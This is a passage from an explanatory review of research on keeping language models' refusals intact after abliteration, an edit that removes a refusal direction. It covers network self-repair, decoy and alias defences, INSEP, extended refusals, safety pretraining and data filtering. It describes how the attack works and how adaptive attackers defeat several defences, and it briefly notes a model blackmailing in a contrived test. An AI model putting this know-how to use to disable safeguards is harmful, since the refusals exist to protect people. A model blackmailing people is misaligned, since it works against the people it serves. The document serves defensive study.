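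Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, in which several heads can do the same job and a later one is inactive if an earlier one has already done it. Removing the earlier head therefore activates the later one. They found evidence for and against this explanation. They warn that ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, so some self-repair may be a by-product of the experiment.

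### Finding the backups

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, looked for parts that become important only after others are removed. Their main example was GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers have studied in unusual detail. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to the store and breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads normally help to supply the name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads, which contribute more when the usual heads are removed.

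Gong and colleagues measured the margin between the scores of the right and wrong names. Removing the three main heads lowered it only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

To check whether the backups were responsible for the repair, the researchers removed the three main heads and held the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had grown, so other parts of the model probably adjusted as well.

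Gong and colleagues prove that no method that examines the parts of an intact model one at a time can always tell a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant part. They instead measured how much more each head mattered after they removed the main heads. This identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When they removed other groups of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

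The evidence beyond this example is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads that the method ranked higher also tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Still, the main result suggests that a map of a safeguard in the intact model may leave out parts that would keep the safeguard working after damage.

### Backups and counterweights

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the "backup" parts of a network are already active before another part is removed, and that the usual ablation methods make them look as if they had just switched on.

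They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the signal from these neurons, the researchers varied its strength, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal was normal, at 0 it favoured neither answer, and at $-1$ it had the value that belonged to the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later part contributed to the right verdict, and found that most contributions followed a straight line:

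$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $a$ is the part's contribution when the signal is neutral, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the part responds to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight.

Suppose $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. The part contributes $-1$ with the normal signal, which counts against the right verdict, and $0.5$ with a neutral signal, which counts in favour of it. The part follows the same line in both cases, but an experimenter who measured only these two points might think that a backup had switched on.

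Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them as counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. A backup that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would have produced a bend instead. In the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads that could be tested also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

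This could explain some of the noise in earlier experiments. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average value changes the signal by an amount that varies between prompts and that the experimenter does not control. But the main evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and the relationship is linear only within the signal's normal range.

The results of the two 2026 papers are easier to reconcile than their terms suggest. The contribution of the eight backups in GPT-2 rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A counterweight with $a = 1.68$ and $\gamma = -1.11$ would produce the same change if deleting the main heads made the signal neutral. The backups also contributed more as Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, which fits a gradual response better than a switch.

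When part of a safeguard is removed, a later part may replace what was lost, or it may only stop cancelling the removed part's contribution. This difference is important, but a single ablation can give the same result in both cases. Suppose that removing a part that contributes 1.5 lowers the total for refusal from 2 to 1.55. A backup may have contributed nothing before the removal and 1.05 after it. Removing the backup as well would then leave 0.5, and the model would no longer refuse. Alternatively, a later part may always have cancelled 1.05 of the original 1.5. The rest of the model was then already supplying 1.55, so the removed part was never necessary, and removing the later part as well would not reduce the total.

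### Self-repair and refusal

These experiments tested how models recall facts, predict ordinary text, choose a name and judge whether a statement is true. None measured self-repair in a safety behaviour. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports that removing attention heads related to safety barely reduced refusal, although another approach could still make the same models comply.

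A refusal rate that stays the same is weak evidence of self-repair, because the removed parts may have contributed little. The rate also records only whether the model refused, not by how much. In the example with a hundred equal parts, the model still refuses after a fall from 2 to 1.2, even though nothing compensates for the removed parts. To establish self-repair, researchers would have to measure how much a part contributes to the margin between refusing and complying, and compare this with how far the margin falls when the part is removed.

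Even strong self-repair would do little to preserve a safeguard if the compensating layers used the same channel as the part they replaced. For example, if an experimenter erases the refusal direction at one layer, later layers may restore it, which would resemble self-repair. But erasing the direction at every layer still stops refusals.

A safeguard would be better protected if a separate channel compensated for the part removed. The closest evidence on refusal suggests that this doesn't happen. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other weakened in later layers.

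## Training refusal so that it survives the loss of one direction

Nothing in ordinary safety training makes a model learn a second way to refuse, because the refusal direction is always available during training. Several research groups have changed the training or the finished weights so that a model still refuses after abliteration.

### Longer refusals

One of the simplest defences changes only what the model says when it refuses. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) point out that chat models tend to open every refusal with the same few words. They suspected that these uniform refusals depend on a narrow signal, which is easy to isolate and remove. A refusal with more content might draw on more of the network.

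The researchers collected 4,289 harmful requests and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write a three-part answer to each: a neutral description of the topic, a clear refusal and a short ethical reason. If a user asks how to fake email addresses for a phishing attack, the answer explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and then describes the harm phishing does. They also added 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the models would stay useful.

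They fine-tuned three open-weight models on these 10,000 examples. They then abliterated the original and retrained versions and asked each one 550 new harmful questions. Another language model judged whether the answers were safe. The knowledge score in the table is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a large set of four-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Model | Refusals before the edit | Refusals after | Coherent answers after | Knowledge before | Knowledge after |
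|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, original | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, extended refusal | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, extended refusal | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, extended refusal | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

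The judge may have counted some incoherent answers as refusals, since gibberish is harmless. About 11% of the retrained Llama model's answers were incoherent after the edit. Even if all of them were included in the 92.7% counted as refusals, the model would still have refused coherently about 82% of the time, roughly four times as often as the edited original. Measured with a second safety classifier, the refusal rates of the three retrained models were between 89 and 95%.

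### What damage to other abilities can show

Removing the direction from an ordinary chat model does little damage to its other abilities, which is one reason abliteration resembles a software crack. The same edit did more damage to two of the three retrained models. The retrained Llama model's knowledge score fell by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 for the original, and the smallest retrained Qwen model's fell by 5.2, compared with 1.3 for its original. Guessing would score 25, so the retrained Llama model lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many versions of the edit, and those that left fewer refusals tended to do more damage to the retrained models' other abilities.

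This damage is evidence that refusal is entangled with the model's other abilities. Removing a direction deletes everything the model represents along it, so if the model also gets worse at answering exam questions, the direction must have carried something the model used to answer them. Chang and Atallah wanted the same kind of entanglement between their guards and the rest of the program.

The middle-sized model does not fit this pattern. It still refused 90.9% of the harmful questions after the edit, but its knowledge score fell by only half a point, less than the original version's did. The score therefore shows hardly any sign of entanglement.

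Even where the damage was larger, another possible explanation is that the edit removed the wrong direction, so resistance to one edit does not prove that the refusal signal is spread out. Abliteration estimates the refusal direction from the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, and new training can change what that difference contains. The edit might then delete something useful and miss a refusal signal that is still concentrated in one direction. Similarly, a cracker who patches the wrong instruction can end up with a damaged program that still requires a serial number.

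Abu Shairah and colleagues cite another measurement as evidence of spreading. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, which the edit reduced by 26 to 38% in the original models and by 10 to 18% in the retrained ones. But an edit that missed the refusal signal would also leave most of the distance intact. The remaining distance doesn't predict refusal either. It was 83 in the edited original Llama model, which refused 21% of requests, and 61 in the edited retrained one, which refused 93%. Distances in differently trained models are not strictly comparable, but the size of the distance alone can't explain why the retrained model still refused most requests.

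Extended refusal spreads refusal over more of the text, because the model describes the topic before it declines. Testing whether it also spreads refusal over more directions requires measuring that spread separately.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, uses such a measure, called stable rank. Imagine a table with one row for each harmful request, showing how the model's activations for that request differ from its average activations for harmless ones. The stable rank of a table $M$ is

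$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\text{sum of the squares of all entries of } M}{\text{the part of that sum along the strongest direction}}$$

The stable rank is 1 if every row points the same way, and 5 if the rows are divided equally among five perpendicular directions.

Labunets uses this to explain why repetitive refusals might produce a concentrated signal. During training, each example pushes the model's final activations towards the direction that stands for the first word of the correct answer. If every refusal begins with "I", every push has a component in the same direction. For a table that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is

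$$\frac{1}{f_{\max}}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the share of refusals that begin with the most common word. It is 1 if they all begin alike, 2 if half of them begin with the most common word, and 10 if ten openings are equally common.

This formula describes the training examples, and their variety might not carry over into the model. Each push also depends on which words the model already expects, and it changes before it reaches earlier layers. Labunets therefore tested the idea on a version of OLMo 2 with one billion weights. More varied openings went with higher stable ranks inside the model, and with refusals that were harder to remove by erasing one direction. This is more direct evidence for spreading than a loss of knowledge is, but it comes from only one small model. It may also help explain why extended refusals work, since they begin with the topic of the request and so have naturally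 varied openings.

### Practising without the direction

A more direct approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. The defences ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART do this in different ways. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes DeepRefusal as forcing the model to rebuild its refusals. The principle resembles dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, except that these defences switch off the part an attacker is most likely to remove.

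However, a model could meet the training goal without spreading refusal out, by moving it to another single direction. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of robustness depends on the estimate of the direction used in training. Harmful and harmless requests still produce clearly different activations, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from the finished model.

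### Aliases and decoys

Hiding the refusal direction is a different strategy from spreading refusal, just as hiding guards in software is different from spreading them. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) changes the weights that write the refusal signal to the residual stream so that they write a random substitute, or alias, instead. Truong then adjusts the later weights that read the stream so that they respond to the alias much as they did to the original signal. This is similar to giving a variable a meaningless name throughout a program, which makes it harder to recognise without changing what the program does.

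Truong measured how strongly two models leaned towards refusing after abliteration, with negative scores indicating a lean towards complying. Aliases raised the score from 5.7 to 7.8 in one model and from −16.0 to −1.3 in the other, which still leaned towards complying. They also lowered the second model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56% to 34%, while the first model lost only about one point.

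Truong acknowledges that the method makes the direction harder to locate but doesn't make refusal stronger. A developer also has to apply it before the model's first release, because anyone with an unprotected copy can edit that copy.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the real refusal signal in place and add a stronger false one. They rewrite a few neurons that previously contributed little, so that when a harmful request activates the refusal signal, these neurons add a large signal at right angles to it. Anyone who compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests will then mostly measure the decoy.

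Suppose the real signal contributes $s$ to the measured difference and the decoy contributes $d$ at right angles. The cosine similarity between the measured direction and the real one is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+d^2}}$$

The overlap between the measured direction and the refusal direction is 0.6 when $s = 3$ and $d = 4$. When $d = 40$, it is only about 0.07, so the measured direction has little to do with refusal. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general limit on this overlap. The limit does not cover how often the model refuses, which they had to measure separately.

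A developer could also add several decoys, in case an attacker removes more than one direction. But if the total strength is fixed at $B$, each of $k$ equal decoys can only have strength $B/\sqrt{k}$. With $B = 40$, for example, the developer could add one decoy of strength 40 or four of strength 20. In the experiments, using more groups of decoys improved protection against the loss of many directions but weakened it against the loss of one.

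Muhamed and colleagues tested decoys on models from six families. After the standard edit, the models complied with 67 to 91% of harmful requests if they had no defence, and with less than 10% if they had decoys. Each run of the method took about two minutes on one graphics processor, whereas the defences that retrain a model took one to fifteen hours.

The results were much worse against an attacker who adapted to the defended model. On the one model tested this way, harmful compliance reached 65% with decoys, compared with 58, 60 and 75% with three defences based on retraining. Decoys did about as well as methods that require much more computation, but none of the four defences protected the model well.

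In another test on the same model, harmful compliance was 18% with decoys and 1.3% with one of the retrained defences. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that entanglement may explain the difference, since training can spread refusal jointly across many weights, whereas a small added edit is easier to find. But three other retrained defences did worse than decoys, with compliance between 24% and 85%, so if entanglement explains the best result, retraining does not reliably produce entanglement.

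The same paper has its own definitions of localised and distributed refusal, based on layers. Refusal is localised if switching off any single layer in the critical region nearly eliminates it, and distributed if many layers contribute to it, so that losing one only weakens it. Even so, one undefended model that Muhamed and colleagues describe as having distributed or sparse refusal complied with 85% of harmful requests after the standard edit, as one would expect if its layers all write to the same direction.

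### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

Brugere and colleagues propose INSEP (short for inseparability), a defence meant to remove the difference that the attacker measures. If harmful and harmless requests have similar activations along the estimated direction, the estimate contains little information about refusal, and removing that direction should do little to weaken it.

To measure how far apart the two groups are, the researchers first find how far each request's activations point along the estimated direction. They then calculate

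$$d = \frac{(\text{mean for harmful requests} - \text{mean for harmless requests})^2}{\text{variance for harmful requests} + \text{variance for harmless requests}}$$

The variance measures how spread out the values within a group are. Suppose harmful requests average 7 and harmless ones 1, and each group has a variance of 1. The separability is then $6^2/2 = 18$. If training moves the means to 4.2 and 4.0, the separability falls to $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$, and the groups overlap almost completely.

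Dividing by the variances prevents a model from lowering the ratio just by shrinking all its activations. If it shrank them to a tenth of their size, the gap between the means would fall from 6 to 0.6, but each variance would fall from 1 to 0.01, and the ratio would still be $0.36/0.02 = 18$.

Training can easily reduce separability by making the model lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, but the model would then stop refusing as well. INSEP therefore combines the separability measure with three other training goals. The model must still refuse the harmful requests it refused before, still answer the harmless ones it answered before, and refuse harmful requests even when given the beginning of a compliant answer. Each training step concentrates on the requests that are currently easiest to tell apart.

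In a model with one billion weights, the researchers measured how well the estimated direction separated new harmful requests from harmless ones. The score fell from 0.997 (nearly perfect) to 0.488 (about chance). A different direction still separated the two groups with a score of 0.999, but removing it did not stop the model from refusing. This second direction also separated the requests in the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal, so Brugere and colleagues conclude that it reflects the content of a request rather than the decision to refuse.

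They reason that refusal in the defended model must depend on some structure that the edit can't remove. That follows from the model's behaviour, but the structure could be spread over many parts or concentrated in one that the edit doesn't reach.

### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They ran five attacks on each defended model, and repeated the training and most of the attacks with different random choices. A second model scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1.

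They did not rank the defences by harm alone, because a model that has stopped working also gives few harmful answers. Their composite score is

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{knowledge}}{\text{original knowledge}}\right)$$

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Only the worst of these three counts, so a low over-refusal rate can't make up for gibberish. A model that refused every request would do no harm but would have a composite score of zero.

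The table gives averages over the eight models, or seven for the refusal aliases. The last column uses whichever attack did best against each defended model.

| Defence | Main idea | Harm | Composite | Composite under the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Make the two kinds of request overlap | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | Redirect the activations behind harmful answers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
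| ART | Practise refusing without the direction | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | Practise refusing with disturbed activations | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | Resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | Practise refusing without the direction | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | Refusal aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Refusal aliases had the second-lowest harm score, partly because some models had lost the ability to answer properly, and they ranked last on the composite score. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended version on at least two models, and ReFAT did so on five.

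On six of the eight models, some other defence scored lower for harm than INSEP, but all six models were damaged. One scored 0.003 for harm but refused 86% of harmless requests. Another scored 0.007, but only 17% of its answers addressed the question. A third scored 0.011, but more than a third of its answers were incoherent. From the harm scores alone, refusal would seem to have survived the attacks almost perfectly.

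Some damaged models failed in ways that look like caution. One gave evasive replies to 163 of 500 harmful requests, typically claiming not to understand what the user wanted. The researchers followed up on each of these replies to see whether the model would comply if the user persisted. It never gave a harmful answer, and in 159 cases it repeated the same reply word for word. Such replies also make refusals hard to count. A search for refusal phrases and a judgement by another language model agreed on 88% of INSEP's answers, but on only 65% of this model's.

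Muhamed and colleagues found the same problem independently. In one of their models, a defence reduced harmful compliance to zero after the standard edit, but the defended model answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Models trained with ReFAT have a higher average harm score than the undefended models. The retraining may itself have weakened refusal, as fine-tuning often does. ReFAT's results also seem to vary greatly between models. Muhamed and colleagues found that it reduced harmful compliance to about 4% in one model but only to 58% in another.

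INSEP's lead is large, but its inventors also designed the comparison. They ran the other defences with their published settings, which may not suit all eight models. When they searched for better settings on one model, the best score among the other defences rose from 0.607 to 0.763, against about 0.865 for INSEP. Tuning therefore accounted for more than half of the original gap on that model. One of the five attacks also resembled something INSEP specifically trains for, but leaving it out changed little. INSEP's average composite was then 0.789, and the next best was 0.540.

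The attacks also used a refusal direction estimated from requests that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues checked whether this mattered by testing one small model with requests from a separate collection. The defended model's harm score was 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended one, so the overlap probably doesn't explain the result for that model.

Brugere and colleagues left two stronger kinds of attack out of their comparison. The first is optimising a new direction against the defended model, and the results with decoys suggest that adapting to a defence can make a large difference. The second is retraining, which they tried only in a side test on one model, where none of the seven defences made much difference. They say INSEP makes attacks that rely on an estimated direction harder, but they do not claim it protects against every attacker.

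*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared developers' older and newer releases of open models and found that the newer ones were not uniformly harder to edit.

### False answers instead of refusals

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal. He trains a model to behave normally as released, but to give fluent, wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone removes its refusals. Insomniac's protection for *Spyro* similarly let a cracked game run but quietly spoiled it.

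Russinovich showed that a model can learn to behave differently after such an edit. He trained a model to write a meaningless marker in response to certain prompts. When he simulated the edit during training, the model wrote the marker in 0.55% of its answers before the real edit and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the rate was 78% before the edit and 0.14% after it.

He then trained eight models to give false answers, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After these seven were attacked, 51 to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained an error that another language model judged fatal to the procedure. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. A human expert's review suggested the true improvement was only about half as large. Attackers can still recover some correct content, and much more from some models than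 from others.

A wrong answer can also be dangerous. In a sample of answers, 6.9% of those from defended models contained changes that might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the wrong answers from undefended models.

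## Safety put in during pretraining

Extended refusals, decoys and INSEP all start with a model that has finished pretraining. By then the model has been trained on a large part of the web, including harmful material, and safety training mainly teaches it when not to use what it has learned. A developer can also change the pretraining text itself. This could make refusal part of how the model handles dangerous subjects in general, and so harder to remove. Leaving harmful information out of the text could also make refusal less important, because the model would not have learned that information.

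### The ingredients of Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to build refusal in from the start. They trained versions of SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights. Classifiers gave each piece of web text a harm score, from 0 for safe text to 5 for the most harmful, and the researchers then prepared the training text in several ways:

- They filtered it, keeping only text that scored 0.
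- They had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3, so that it explained the danger or the history. A web page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it.
- They turned text that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and gives a reason. They also turned these dialogues into articles about ethics, which they call moral education.
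- They inserted a special tag at random points in harmful text and never in safe text, so that the model would learn to tell the two apart.

Every version then went through instruction fine-tuning that included examples of refusal, after which they all seemed about equally safe. Differences appeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models further on school mathematics problems. Such harmless training often weakens refusal.

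| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests answered after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | about 8% |

Filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data, with no other change, made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each later addition reintroduced some of the material along with a response to it.

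Part of the improvement was present before the models were fine-tuned to refuse. Right after pretraining, the standard model produced harmful continuations for 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model.

Adding the tags during pretraining worked much better than adding them later. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the model still answered about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model learned in pretraining. But pretraining also uses far more text than fine-tuning, so the model may have benefited from seeing more tags as well as seeing them earlier.

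Maini and colleagues found no loss on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction, but their results section reports none on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

### Which versions kept refusing after abliteration

Mathematics training damages refusal by accident, whereas *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate damage. The study compared six of the model versions that Maini and colleagues had released, and four ordinary open models, with an abliterated copy of each. All 20 models answered the same 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and GPT-5 labelled each of the 2,000 answers as a refusal or not.

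The refusal counts depended heavily on the choice of judge. Two people labelled 200 answers to ten of the prompts and agreed on 195 of them. GPT-5's refusal counts correlated with the human counts at about 0.98. A search for refusal phrases reached about 0.75, and one smaller model's counts had a negative correlation. Models were also poor judges of their own refusals. SmolLM2 labelled nearly all of its family's answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that GPT-5 counted as compliance.

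The table shows how abliteration affected refusals of harmful prompts in the six versions.

| Pretraining text | Rewritten text | Refusal dialogues | Tags | Refusals of harmful prompts after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | no | no | no | Fell |
| Safest only | no | no | no | Fell |
| Safest plus one addition | yes | no | no | Fell sharply, from the highest starting point |
| Safest plus two additions | yes | yes | no | Fell less |
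| Safest plus two additions | yes | no | yes | Fell only slightly |
| Safest plus all three additions | yes | yes | yes | Fell least |

The version with only rewritten text added refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward. A high refusal rate before the edit therefore did not predict how well refusal would survive it. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so no version kept refusing harmful prompts by refusing everything.

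Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is among the easiest kinds of safety training to neutralise. But none of the six versions had refusal dialogues as the only safety data in its pretraining. The closest is the version trained on unfiltered text, which didn't learn to refuse until fine-tuning. Adding refusal dialogues to the rewritten text made refusal harder to remove.

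### Whether refusal had spread

Agnihotri and colleagues think the full combination resists the edit because it spreads safety signals across the model's activations. That is plausible, but they did not measure where the signals were. They counted refusals after one kind of edit, and at least two other explanations fit those counts.

The edit may have removed the wrong direction, as it may have done with extended refusals. This is a particular concern with tags, which are meant to make the model represent harmful text more distinctly. If the removed direction mostly reflected harmful content rather than the decision to refuse, the tags would have acted as an accidental decoy. INSEP resists the same kind of edit by doing almost the opposite of what the tags are meant to do, so we can't infer a particular internal arrangement from resistance alone.

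The other possibility is that the edit worked but the model had little inclination to comply anyway. Recall that a model leans towards refusing when the margin $m = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}}$ is positive. Suppose that in both an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained one, a single direction adds 5 to the refusal score:

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad m = (1 + 5) - 4 = 2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1 - 4 = -3 \ \text{ after the edit}$$

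$$\text{safety-pretrained:}\quad m = (3 + 5) - 2 = 6 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 3 - 2 = 1 \ \text{ after the edit}$$

The second model has a refusal signal exactly as concentrated as the first one's, but it keeps refusing because pretraining made refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely to begin with. The fall from 44% to 11% before any fine-tuning suggests that Safety Pretraining does something like this. That would still be useful protection, and in a sense a second safeguard, but the refusal direction itself would not have spread. A direct measure of spread, such as the stable rank that Labunets used, could help distinguish these explanations.

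Qwen3, one of the models made without Safety Pretraining, also lost no refusals. Its refusal may be spread out for some other reason, or the edit, which used the same settings for every model, may have missed its target. Either way, a model can pass this test without the ingredients that Agnihotri and colleagues credit for passing it.

The sample is also small. If a model refuses 45 of 50 harmful prompts, its true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be from 79 to 96%. For 40 of 50, the range is 67 to 89%, which overlaps with the first. Fifty prompts are enough to show that some versions lost a large part of their refusals, but not to rank the best versions. The paper reports no error bars and gives "Too expensive" as the reason, although the existing answers were enough to estimate some of the uncertainty.

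The versions also differed in their fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues gave the models with tags some extra tagged examples at that stage so that they would keep interpreting the tags correctly, and those examples could account for some of the tagged versions' advantage. The evidence supports combining several ingredients in practice, at least in a model of this size, but the explanation remains a hypothesis.

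### A model that never learned

All these versions were meant to know about harmful subjects and respond well to them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep one kind of dangerous knowledge out of a model. They removed text about biology that someone might misuse, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

The stricter of the two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which removed about 8% of the text. The other filter worked the same way for most of training, but in the last stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

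O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. The original questions measured knowledge poorly, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

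The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. Earlier safeguards, added to finished models, typically failed within several hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when it processes harmful material.

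O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect the training text to be harder to get. The collection they used had 24,453 documents, and its creators reported spending over $200,000 on it and the accompanying test questions. Collecting truly dangerous material could take more expertise. Nobody knows how the effort of collecting such text relates to how much a model would learn from it.

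Supplying the information in the prompt was much more effective. The researchers had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well on these questions when the abstract was in the prompt, because they could still read and reason about text they had never seen. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking still resisted answering. Every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

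This weakness matters less if the user already has the passage, because someone who can find the right paper can also read it. It matters more for a model that can search the web by itself, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could do the same search.

### Why there is no check to remove

Suppose a developer sells a trial version of a drawing program that can't save files. If the trial version contains the code for saving and a check blocks it, a cracker can patch the check. A network of guards would make this harder, but the program would save files once the cracker had disabled them all. If the developer left out the code for saving, there would be nothing to patch, and the cracker would have to write that code or get it from someone else.

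A refusal corresponds to the checks, however widely the model distributes it. The knowledge is still in the weights, so removing the refusal makes that knowledge available. A model with filtered training data corresponds to a program with the code missing. Such a model may not refuse at all, and the ones that O'Brien and colleagues tested had no instruction fine-tuning. Anyone who wants a correct answer from it has to supply the missing information through training or the prompt.

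Tamper resistance measures how hard it is to change a behavior in models trained to refuse, but how hard it is to teach missing facts in models whose pretraining data was filtered. As few as 100 harmless training examples can weaken refusal, even though they contain nothing about the subjects the model then discusses. The filtered models had to learn the missing facts from relevant text, and 300 million tokens were not enough to undo the protection.

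A model trained without information about a virus can't help a vaccine researcher who is studying it, whereas a model trained to refuse can turn down one request about the virus and help with another, depending on what the user seems to want. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could turn this gap to its advantage by giving the model access to a database of sensitive material only when it is working for trusted users.

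*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), from Anthropic, studies a compromise in which knowledge with both good and bad uses is confined to particular modules of a language model, which the developer can switch on or off. If a company published such a model with a module switched off but still in the file, a user could presumably switch it back on, much as a cracker patches a check. If the company left the module out, the user would face the same problem as with a model trained on filtered data, provided the knowledge really was confined to that module.

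O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subjects, hoping to protect them further. This slightly slowed relearning in some cases, but it did no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess, and that the unconnected false documents did not form a coherent false belief.

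The results come from fairly small models, one subject and tests of factual recall. The 10,000-step figure is evidence only about the attack methods tested, and a determined attacker might find a better one.

### Knowledge and habits

Filtering worked well in *Deep Ignorance* but slightly backfired in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because they removed knowledge, while Maini and colleagues were trying to remove a propensity (a tendency to behave in a certain way). Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. But a model can be rude or go along with a bad request without having seen any particular document. O'Brien and colleagues tested several models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

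The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the two projects also used different models and tests. Research at Google DeepMind supports part of it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that the company's Gemini model acquires when fine-tuned on examples from another model, the teacher. Removing examples with an obvious unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers eliminated blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, while dropping those prompts did not.

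So the remaining examples must have carried the trait in a form the filter couldn't detect, while good answers to the right prompts could counteract it. This fits what Maini and colleagues found, since they improved safety by adding good responses rather than by deleting bad text. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which features of them, transfer the behaviour.

A trait can be spread over the training data without being spread over the weights. Thousands of varied examples might all strengthen one direction in the activations. The trait would then be hard to keep out by filtering the data, even though an edit to the finished model could easily remove it.

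### How far alignment training carries over

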